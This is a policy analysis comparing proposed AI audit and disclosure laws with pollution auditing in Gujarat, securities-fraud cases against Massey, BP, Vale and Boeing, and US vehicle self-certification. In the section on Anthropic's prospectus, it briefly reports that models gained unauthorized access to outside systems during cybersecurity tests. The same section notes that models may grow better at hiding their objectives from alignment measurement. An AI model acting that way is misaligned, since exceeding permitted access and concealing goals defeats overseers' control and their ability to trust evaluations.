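The Illinois audits begin in 2028. Levi and colleagues write that the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain each deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor needs expertise in frontier model safety and, according to the law firm Cooley, must have none of the conflicts of interest the Act specifies. The developer has 30 days to publish the redacted report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A developer that skips the audit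 faces the Act's usual penalties.

The developer still hires the auditor. Gujarat's old system also had rules about expertise and honesty, but they failed because auditors depended on their clients and hardly anybody repeated their work. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An audit team in Gujarat could serve 15 plants, so it would lose about 7 per cent of its work if one left. An auditor with four AI developers as equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

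California passed two voluntary measures in September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems under the direction of a state agency. These organizations must have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Companies that want an assessment will presumably choose and pay the assessor, as with other voluntary audits.

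| System | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor checks | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Pollution against legal limits | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Pollution against legal limits | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | No routine re-check; the state receives the report |
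| New York, RAISE Act | No audit | No audit | No audit | No audit |
| California, SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Presumably the company | Safety risks and compliance with state law | No re-check announced; the state sets requirements for assessors |
| California, AB 1405 | The company, with a state registry to consult | Presumably the company | Depends on the audit | No re-check announced; the state sets standards for auditors |

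The American system for auditing company accounts falls between Gujarat's old and new systems. Listed companies hire their own auditors, but since 2002 a nonprofit corporation has decided who may audit them, and it can investigate and fine auditors. Illinois has no comparable body to oversee AI auditors. California's registry could become such a body if the state gave it the staff and power to re-examine audits.

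Illinois could also copy more of the Gujarat trial without much new administration. Its emergency management agency can already charge the large developers fees to pay for administering the Act. With the legislature's permission, the agency could collect the auditors' pay in the same way, assign an auditor to each developer and have a second team repeat part of the work.

Repeating an AI audit would be harder than taking another sample of waste water, because two competent teams might honestly disagree about how much a model helps with biological weapons. But much of what the Illinois auditor has to check is simpler. For example, if a framework promises an outside test before each release, a second auditor can look at the contract and the dates of the test and the release.

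### Auditing a promise that the developer wrote

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, however weak that framework is. A developer that promised only to have a manager consider the danger can release a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon and still pass, as long as the manager did so.

Some promises are too vague to audit. *Show Your Work* cites a framework that says the developer "may also solicit external expert input". The developer keeps this promise whether or not it ever asks an expert. The prospect of a bad audit report gives developers another reason to make vague promises.

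Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, but three technology industry groups opposed it for a related reason. They argued that it was too early for compulsory audits because AI has no certified auditors, established audit methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the industry has until 2028 to develop them and that the audit is modest enough to work without an agreed standard of safety. The reply seems right for specific promises, but the auditors in Gujarat also had legal limits set by their regulator, which better methods alone can't give an AI auditor. Because of those limits, an honest reading could show that a plant was breaking the law.

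Recent proposals would go further. The NYU center wants the Illinois agency to publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and it wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks. When California's two bills became law, OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments, according to CIO Dive. An assessor who tests the model itself could find a danger that the developer's framework ignores. But someone would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined standard.

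Until a legislature acts, a simpler change would be to require auditors to list every commitment that was too vague to check. The list would give developers some reason to write commitments specific enough for an auditor to tell whether they were kept.

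## Court records: what happens to firms that make false safety claims

Auditors and monitors can expose a false statement, but a company has little to fear unless a court or regulator then punishes the company for it. SB 53 is too new to have a body of rulings, but securities law has one because investors who lose money after a disaster often sue, claiming the company misled them about safety.

### What an investor has to prove

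Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule that forbids misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. An investor who sues under it has to prove five main things:

- The company made a false or misleading statement.
- The statement was material to investors.
- The company knew that it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.
- The investor relied on it.
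- The falsehood caused the investor to lose money.

The Supreme Court made reliance easier to show in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which lets investors in widely traded shares presume that the market price reflected what the company said in public. An investor who has never heard of system cards could therefore sue over a false one, as long as the falsehood affected the price.

Intent is much harder to prove. Under a 1995 statute, investors' complaints must set out facts that support a "strong inference" that the company lied or was reckless. Investors usually can't demand internal documents until a judge has accepted the complaint, so they have to rely on former employees, leaks and official investigations. These may be the only sources of evidence about an AI developer's private test results.

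The SEC has an easier task because it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, and for some charges it needs to show only negligence. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a false registration statement without proving intent and usually without proving reliance.

California's attorney general has to prove less under SB 53 than investors do when they sue, because the state doesn't need to show that anyone bought shares or lost money. A developer still isn't liable if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. False statements are therefore easier to punish under SB 53, but the penalty is usually much smaller.

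### Three sentences that a safety framework might contain

Suppose that an AI developer listed on a stock exchange publishes these sentences, none of which turns out to be true:

- "Safety is at the heart of everything we build."
- "By the end of next year, we expect our security to protect our model weights from all but the most capable governments."
- "Before each major release, outside experts test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon."

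Courts would probably treat the slogan about safety as puffery, a claim too vague for anyone to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a suit over a health insurer's statements about its integrity and commitment to following the rules, even though regulators had found serious violations. But a general assurance is riskier when a company gives it in response to a specific concern that it knows is justified.

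The sentence about security is a forecast, and the 1995 statute gives forecasts a safe harbour. The company is protected if it labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without these, investors still have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. Several courts have held that good enough warnings protect even a forecast the company didn't believe. But the safe harbour applies only to suits by private investors, so it is no defence against the SEC, and it doesn't cover a company's first public offering or claims about the present. If the developer had falsely added that it had already hired a security team, investors could sue over that part.

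Of the three sentences, only the one about outside experts would expose the company to much risk, because one release without the test would make it false. Investors would still need evidence that managers knew the test had been skipped, and the share price would have to fall when the truth came out. If the company skipped the test and nothing bad happened, there might be no loss to sue over, but the attorney general could still seek a penalty under SB 53.

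A developer could also leave out the sentence about experts. The Supreme Court narrowed liability for silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and it hadn't told investors how a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel might affect demand. Its shares fell about 41 per cent in a day when it announced that customers were leaving. SEC rules may have required a warning, but the Court held unanimously that private investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

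A developer that publishes nothing about whether its model can carry out cyberattacks has made a pure omission, while one that writes that the model "performed safely in our cybersecurity tests" and leaves out the one test that went badly has told a half-truth. SB 53 partly closes the gap left by pure omissions by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Under the Macquarie ruling, the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and buyers in a public offering can still sue when a registration statement omits something the rules required.

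Calling a framework voluntary doesn't remove the legal risk of making false claims about it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as the company's voluntary framework. A company may be free not to have such a policy, but it may still mislead investors if it says it follows one and doesn't.

### Massey, BP, Vale and Boeing

Massey Energy told investors that its safety record was better than the industry's, citing a low rate of injuries that kept miners off work. After an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in April 2010, investors sued, alleging that the rate was false and that the company had hidden a dangerous record of violations. Judge Irene Berger let the suit go ahead in 2012. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, settled it in 2014 for $265 million.

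Federal investigators found that the mine's operator had kept two sets of books, and they announced this only after the explosion. The internal set listed hazards that were missing from the set for inspectors.

Prosecutors also charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, over a statement after the explosion that the company did not condone violations and strove to follow every rule at all times. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of the charges about misleading investors and regulators. A company's claim that it strove to follow the rules is hard to disprove beyond reasonable doubt. The jury convicted him only of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, for which he got a year in prison.

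BP's case began two weeks after Massey's, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico. BP told investors that about 5,000 barrels a day were leaking, though its internal estimates were much higher. A government task force later put the flow at more than 52,700 barrels a day. BP paid $525 million to the SEC in 2012 and $175 million to investors in 2016 over its statements about the leak.

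Investors who bought BP shares before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill alleged that the company had exaggerated its progress on safety after a refinery explosion killed 15 people in 2005. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), an appeals court refused to let them sue as a group for their losses from the spill. Some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk, so the court could not assume that all had been harmed in the same way.

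This problem would affect almost any suit over a rare catastrophe. Suppose that a disaster would take $40 off a company's $100 share price. The real probability of the disaster is 3 per cent, but the company's lie has led investors to think it is 1 per cent. They have therefore overpaid by 2 per cent of $40, or 80 cents a share. If the disaster happens, they lose $40 a share, but the lie added only 80 cents to the price they paid. A company that has to pay back 80 cents a share has much less reason to be honest than one that has to pay $40.

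The Brazilian mining company Vale made more specific claims, assuring investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that 100 per cent of its dams had certificates of stability, according to Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho collapsed, killing 270 people and reducing the company's market value by more than $4 billion. The SEC alleged that the dam had failed to meet international safety standards for years while Vale's sustainability reports reassured investors (*Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023).

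The certificates existed, but the SEC disputed how Vale had obtained them. It alleged, among other things, that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to get them, according to NYU SEED, a database of SEC enforcement actions. In Gujarat, too, auditors depended on the plants they audited, and an auditor's approval is less reliable when the auditor is less free to refuse it.

Vale paid a penalty of $25 million and about $30.9 million in returned gains and interest, according to Appel (2023). It admitted nothing, and the SEC agreed not to oppose dismissal of its intentional fraud claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023) reported. Critics called the settlement a slap on the wrist. Vale had reported a net profit of $16.7 billion the year before, according to The Brazilian Report, so the total equaled about 29 hours of profit.

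Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, Boeing called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", according to the SEC's announcement, *Boeing to Pay $200 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022). The SEC found that Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew by then that the flight control system posed a continuing danger. ABS-CBN News reported that after the second crash, the company and Muilenburg said there had been "no surprise or gap" in the plane's certification, despite knowing of contrary information.

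In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC charged negligence, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $200 million over misleading info on 737 MAX* (2022), so it did not have to prove intent to deceive. Although the line about the safest planes in the skies sounds like puffery by itself, it was risky because Boeing used it to calm fears about a specific crash while knowing about a specific fault.

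| Company | Deaths | When it made the disputed statements | Paid for misleading investors | Time from disaster to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massey | 29 | Mostly before the explosion | $265 million | 4 years |
| BP | 11 | After the explosion | $525 million to the SEC, $175 million to investors | 2½ and 6 years |
| Vale | 270 | Before the collapse | $55.9 million | 4 years |
| Boeing | 346 | After each crash | $200 million, and $1 million from its former chief executive | 4 years after the first crash |

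In all four cases, the punishment came years after people had died. BP's payments were for understating a disaster that had already begun, so the prospect of paying could hardly have prevented the disaster. Honesty was most likely to have saved lives at Boeing, where a frank statement in November 2018 might have led airlines or regulators to ground the plane before the second crash killed 157 people.

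The SEC can punish a misleading claim even when there has been no disaster. In 2024 it fined Keurig $1.5 million for saying that its coffee pods could be recycled without mentioning that two large recycling companies had doubts about accepting them. But somebody had to have a reason to check the claim, and a disaster gives investigators, journalists and lawyers a very strong one. These four cases can't show how many other companies made false safety claims and were never caught.

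### Do the suits make companies more honest, or safer?

Some court rulings and statutes have suddenly made it harder to sue some companies but not others, which gives researchers a comparison group. In 1999, the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled that investors had to meet an especially strict standard when alleging intent. Justin Hopkins found in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (2018) that companies under that court then misreported their accounts more often, relative to companies elsewhere. This suggests that the threat of suits had deterred some of them from misreporting. However, the ruling came at the height of the dot-com boom, and the court's territory includes Silicon Valley, where the boom probably gave companies unusual reasons to exaggerate.

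Nevada protected directors and officers from most liability under state law in 2001. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found in *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014) that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 per cent more likely to have to correct their accounts. But companies choose where to incorporate, and Barzuza and Smith think the law attracted those that wanted lax rules, so the figure can't show how much the law changed anyone's behavior.

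Studies disagree about how the risk of lawsuits affects the amount companies disclose. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), Joel Houston and colleagues found that companies published more earnings forecasts when lawsuits became more likely and fewer when they became less likely. A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to announce bad news early, before more people buy its shares at too high a price.

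Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found the opposite in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018). They studied 23 states that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies there then published more forecasts and longer discussions of their business. Both results may be right, since the legal changes affected different kinds of suit.

Companies seem to become more guarded after being sued. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk followed companies that investors had sued over their disclosures and found that they gave out less information afterwards, even though the law had tried to make forecasts legally safer. An AI developer that had paid a large settlement over one sentence in a system card would probably publish a shorter card next time, unless the law specified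 what had to be in it.

Companies can also avoid making an awkward finding. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its framework in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Liability for breaking a promise strengthens this incentive, because a company that admits the promise now applies can be penalized for breaking it.

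These studies counted corrected accounts, forecasts and pages. None measured whether anyone was safer. The study of American mines is still the closest evidence on physical safety, but the mine owners were reprinting public records and had little room to lie, so the study can't show what liability for false statements added.

One settlement did require changes that might affect safety. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee the safety of its planes, and the directors settled for $237.5 million in November 2021, according to the Reuters report *Boeing to pay $200 million to settle U.S. charges*. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with expertise in fields such as aviation or product safety, and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. But the suit was about neglecting safety rather than lying about it, so an AI developer's directors could face a similar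 one even if every system card were accurate.

### Who pays, and who is left out

The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million. Companies buy this insurance to cover suits against their directors and officers and, usually, securities suits against the company itself. The policies exclude deliberate fraud, but typically only after a court has issued a final ruling that fraud occurred. Nearly all securities suits that survive a motion to dismiss settle before such a ruling, so the exclusion rarely applies.

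Insurers could in principle regulate their clients by inspecting them and charging careless ones more. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers considered a company's governance when setting prices but hardly monitored its conduct afterwards. The price differences were probably too small to change how managers behaved.

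Individuals seldom pay much. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of listed companies had paid anything from their own pockets. But the SEC's standard settlement terms bar people from recovering penalties from insurers, so Muilenburg had to pay his $1 million penalty himself, though he had left Boeing with $62 million in pay and pension benefits.

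A deeper objection to shareholder suits is that shareholders are mostly paying each other. When a company settles, money that belongs to its current shareholders goes to people who bought shares while the lie kept the price up. Suppose a pension fund buys 100 shares of one company and sells 100 shares of another, each at a price inflated by $10. It loses $1,000 on the first lie and gains $1,000 on the second. A fund that trades in hundreds of companies will roughly break even on such lies, even without lawsuits. If every case then ends in a settlement, the fund receives money as a buyer, pays as a continuing owner, and loses its share of the lawyers' fees and insurance costs. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, made this argument in *Reforming the Securities Class Action* (2006) and concluded that the suits compensate investors poorly and should target the managers responsible instead.

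Defenders of the suits reply that the main purpose is to deter fraud. Even if the gains and losses from lies cancel out for the pension fund, the lies still send capital to the wrong companies and make investors spend money checking what companies tell them. James Spindler argues against the circularity objection in *We Have a Consensus on Fraud on the Market – And It's Wrong* (2017), on the grounds that the prospect of paying damages can remove shareholders' reason to tolerate fraud. Private suits also continue when a regulator is short of staff or has lost interest. Massey's investors recovered $265 million even though the SEC did not penalize the company.

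The defence is fairly convincing for false accounts, where the people who can sue are the people the lie was meant to fool, but it is weaker for false safety claims, because the people most at risk can't bring this kind of suit. The families of the dead miners had no claim to the $265 million unless they owned Massey shares. They received money in other ways, including $1.5 million for each family under Alpha's agreement with federal prosecutors and separate settlements between Alpha and the families.

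In most disasters, liability for the harm itself is much larger than liability for misleading investors. BP put the total cost of the Deepwater Horizon spill at about $65 billion in 2018, and the $700 million for misleading investors was about 1 per cent of that. If the prospect of paying the other 99 per cent did not make BP careful enough, a slightly larger payment for misleading investors would hardly have done so. But if victims can't trace the harm to a particular AI model, its developer might escape liability for that harm, and the developer's statements could be the easiest thing to sue over. In *Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (2022), Emily Strauss found that securities suits in which the direct victims were people other than shareholders were less likely than others to be dismissed, and settled for more.

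### Securities law reaches AI developers

The SEC first brought cases about exaggerated AI claims, sometimes called "AI washing", against much smaller companies. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had falsely said that it used clients' data in machine learning to choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about how often its drive-through ordering system needed human help. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million, alleging that workers overseas secretly completed purchases the app was supposed to make by itself.

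These companies had described what their technology did, and investigators could check the description by looking at how the work was done. It would be harder to prove that a developer had lied about a danger its own experts disagreed on.

The largest developers used to raise money from a small number of private investors, but that is changing. SpaceX, which has an AI division, raised $75 billion in a public offering in June 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November by selling shares at $83 each (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidential paperwork for a public offering but had not decided on timing (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Its offering will probably not happen until 2027 (Barmann, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite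 a Spooked Market*, 2026).

Anthropic's offering exposes it to damages claims far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. It sold about 980 million shares. If the registration statement contained a false safety claim, and its discovery pushed the share price $10 below the offering price, buyers could seek up to $9.8 billion without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic would not owe damages for any part of the fall that it could show had another cause, such as a general drop in technology shares.

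The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus takes up about 94 of some 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In it, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as they get better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that the company also admits models may advance faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

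Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's IPO filing, argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety, because it wants to look as normal as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Securities law would lead one to expect this. The company has to tell investors about dangers to their money, and a risk to the public belongs in the document mainly because it could become a risk to the share price.

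The warnings also protect Anthropic, because if one of its models contributed to a catastrophe, investors would find it hard to argue that the company had hidden the possibility. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that, before the SEC made such warnings compulsory, companies more likely to be sued wrote more of them, updated them more and made them easier to read. So fear of liability can lead companies to write more, and more clearly, about general risks.

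In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a warning that something *could* happen can mislead if it has already happened. Anthropic's prospectus discloses that its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, it also reports that the company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If a suit got far enough, investors' lawyers could check that statement against Anthropic's internal records, but they could do very little with a statement about what AI might one day do to humanity.

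Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history despite warning that its product could endanger humanity. Its shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price and were still up 14 per cent that afternoon. They might have risen more without the warnings, so we can't conclude from the price that investors ignored them.

Anthropic has already faced lawsuits and inquiries over ordinary business claims. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus discloses a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a consumer case in which a judge let customers pursue key claims over the promise that a subscription gave "5x or 20x more usage" and dismissed others. A numerical promise is easier to test in court than a promise to be responsible.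 California's suit against OpenAI, filed three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, concerns harm to the public rather than to investors.

OpenAI's investors have some protection while it remains private. Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales of shares, and the safe harbour for forecasts generally does not protect a company that does not yet file public reports. But because the shares have no public market price, each investor would have to prove they personally relied on the false statement. The public also can't read OpenAI's draft registration statement while it is confidential.

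Securities law also gives insiders at both companies a financial reason to speak up. When someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. An employee whose tip led to a settlement the size of Boeing's could receive $20 million to $60 million. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation but pays them nothing, and its maximum penalty for a single violation would be too small to qualify for an SEC-style reward.

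## The record of vehicle self-certification in the United States

Securities law mostly lets companies describe their safety in their own words and punishes them if they deceive investors. American vehicle law starts with a government standard, so officials can buy a car and test whether the maker's claim to meet that standard is true. Car makers have certified their own vehicles since the late 1960s, so there is a long record of what happens when officials check only after the cars go on sale.

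### From certification to recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, which cover brakes, seat belts, tyres, roof strength and other features. The 1966 Safety Act requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, according to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook for new companies. An objective standard can't simply tell companies to make safe cars, because two laboratories must be able to run the same test and agree on the result.

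The manufacturer must certify that each vehicle meets every standard that applies to it, and must take "reasonable care" in doing so. It doesn't have to show NHTSA any test results before it starts selling. NHTSA publishes test procedures, but these apply to the agency's own tests, a longstanding position it restated in NHTSA (2020). A manufacturer can therefore certify a car using different tests or a computer simulation, as long as it takes reasonable care to determine whether the car complies.

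NHTSA has run spot tests since 1968. Each year it buys a selection of models from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories, according to *OVSC Mission*, the agency's description of its compliance office's work. Because the cars come from dealers, a manufacturer can't prepare a special one for the test. The manufacturer can read the test procedure and design its cars to pass, but NHTSA warns that a procedure may be less severe than the standard, so a car that passes may still violate the standard.

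If a car fails, the manufacturer can examine it and question the laboratory, and NHTSA's engineers decide whether to investigate further. Most companies would rather recall the model than fight. If a company refuses to recall it, NHTSA can hold a public hearing, and the head of the agency can then rule that the car violates the standard.

A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so the law also covers safety defects. A manufacturer that finds one has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must then notify owners and normally repair the cars for free. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, but NHTSA can order one. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits NHTSA, counted 1,384 recalls of light passenger vehicles from 2012 to 2016, or about 277 a year. Recalls of all kinds of vehicles and equipment have lately numbered about 1,000 a year.

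NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 for each violation and about $139 million for a related series of them. These 2025 caps still apply because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment, according to the Federal Register's *Civil Monetary Penalties 2026 Adjustment* (2026). (NHTSA's handbook still lists an older figure of $27,168 per violation.) Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, so a defect in 5,000 cars is enough to reach the higher cap. SB 53 has no such rule for counting violations.

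NHTSA, which does all this, is a small agency. It asked Congress for $211.9 million for vehicle safety for fiscal year 2027, about $13 for each of the roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks Americans buy in a year.

### How many lives the standards saved

NHTSA estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million nonfatal injuries between 1968 and 2019, as Collision Repair Mag reported. In a technical report for the agency, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) put the benefits over those 52 years at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion.

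The agency can't count lives saved directly, so it estimates them from recorded deaths. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, an earlier version of the estimate, Kahane started with the deaths in a national database of fatal crashes and calculated how many more there would have been without the cars' safety equipment. If a technology cuts the risk of death by a fraction *e*, then *D* deaths in cars that have it would have been *D*/(1 − *e*) deaths without it. For example, if 800 people die in cars with an air bag that cuts the risk by 20 per cent, 1,000 would have died without the air bag, so it saved 200.

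The answer depends heavily on *e*. If the air bag cuts the risk by only 10 per cent, the same 800 deaths imply 89 lives saved. According to Jensen, writing for the news organization FairWarning, NHTSA takes its values of *e* from its own studies of each technology and concedes that no database has the information needed for an exact count.

The estimates also include benefits that did not come from the standards alone. Kahane's estimate begins in 1960, seven years before NHTSA issued its first standard, so it includes equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved in that total, and far more Americans wore them after states began to require it in the 1980s.

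Even a much smaller number would still be a great success for binding standards, but it would not be evidence for self-certification. If Congress had kept the same standards but made NHTSA approve every design before sale, seat belts would have saved just as many people. To judge self-certification, we would need to know how many cars on sale fall short of the standards and whether fewer would if officials had tested them first, and the lives-saved estimates don't measure either.

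The best-known scandals NHTSA dealt with involved defects rather than cars that plainly failed a standard. The companies were in a much better position than the government to discover those defects.

### Firestone and the early-warning reports

In August 2000, Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres because the tread could peel off at speed. Many were on Ford Explorers, which tended to roll over when the tread came off, and NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths to the tyres. Ford had already replaced tyres in several other countries, but no rule required it to tell NHTSA. In 1998, an analyst at an insurance company had told NHTSA about 21 tyre failures, but the agency didn't follow up.

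Congress passed the TREAD Act that autumn. Manufacturers now have to send NHTSA regular "early-warning" reports on claims that their vehicles killed or injured someone, with counts of customer complaints, property damage claims and warranty repairs. They must also report safety campaigns abroad. These reports are meant to help officials spot a pattern before the company admits to a defect. Outsiders have less chance of spotting it because NHTSA keeps much of the data confidential.

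A company can defeat this system by omitting information from its reports. From 2003 to 2014, Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury. In 2015 it paid $70 million in penalties for this and for omitting some warranty claims. The omissions lasted 11 years, which suggests that NHTSA was not routinely checking the reports against any other source.

### General Motors' ignition switch

The early-warning system also failed when NHTSA had useful information in its files. In 2002 an engineer at General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine and disable the air bags while the car was moving. In 2006 the engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so GM staff who later investigated the crashes had trouble working out why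 newer cars were safer.

NHTSA first looked at the GM air bags as a possible safety problem in 2007, according to Work Truck's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*. By then the agency had a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash that suggested a link to the ignition switch, but it never opened a formal investigation. The explanation came out because Brooke Melton's parents sued GM after she died in a 2010 crash, and an engineer working for their lawyer compared an old switch with a new one.

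GM began its recall in February 2014. According to prosecutors, some of its staff had known since about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the air bags, so the company missed its five-day deadline by well over a year. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA fined the company $35 million, which was the legal maximum at the time and about two hours of GM's revenue. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to resolve criminal charges that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA and misled customers, but prosecutors charged no individual employees.

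The switch was below GM's own specification from the start, but vehicle law did not make that an offence by itself. SB 53 is stricter in this respect, because it requires large AI developers to comply with their own frameworks.

### Takata's false test results

Takata, a Japanese company, made air bag inflators for many of the world's car makers. Heat and humidity could damage the propellant over the years until the inflator burst and threw pieces of metal at the driver. The defect has killed 28 people in the United States and led to the largest recall in the country's history, covering about 67 million inflators.

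For about 15 years, Takata removed or changed bad results in the test reports it gave car makers, who relied on these reports when they chose the inflators. NHTSA's spot tests were unlikely to reveal the danger because they use new cars, and most of the inflators that burst were several years old. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion, most of it to car makers. It went bankrupt a few months later, which also shows that a firm liable for enormous harm can be made to pay only so much.

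A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model relies on the system card in much the same way. It can run its own tests, as the car makers could have, but companies use a supplier's results to avoid that work.

### What the auditors found at NHTSA

After the GM recalls, the transport secretary asked the department's inspector general, Calvin Scovel, to examine NHTSA's defect investigations. In his 2015 audit, he blamed weak data analysis, understaffing, poor training, and the way the agency used its authority over car makers. Scovel (2014), in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, told senators that his office had already published three audits since 2002 recommending improvements to these investigations.

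The next major audit of NHTSA's defect investigations, by the Department of Transportation OIG (2023), sampled cases from 2018, 2019 and 2021. The agency had missed its own deadlines in 33 of 35 cases (Automotive Report, *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes*). The auditors did credit it with reorganizing the investigations office and modernizing its data systems (Center for Auto Safety, *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation*). A separate OIG audit found that weaknesses in training and guidance limited NHTSA's ability to set and enforce vehicle safety standards.

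NHTSA has half a century of experience, legal power to demand documents and a large public database of complaints. If it still struggles to act on what companies send it, California's Office of Emergency Services will probably find it hard to use confidential summaries of AI risk well, because it has much less experience with AI than NHTSA has with vehicles.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

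Federal standards cover a car's brakes in detail but include very little on how software should drive. As of July 2026, the government was still working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For now, NHTSA relies on companies' reports and its power to recall defective vehicles, which makes automated driving the part of vehicle regulation most like SB 53.

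In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced kind of driver assistance, as described in CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021). An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some places or conditions, while this kind of driver assistance steers and controls the speed as a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

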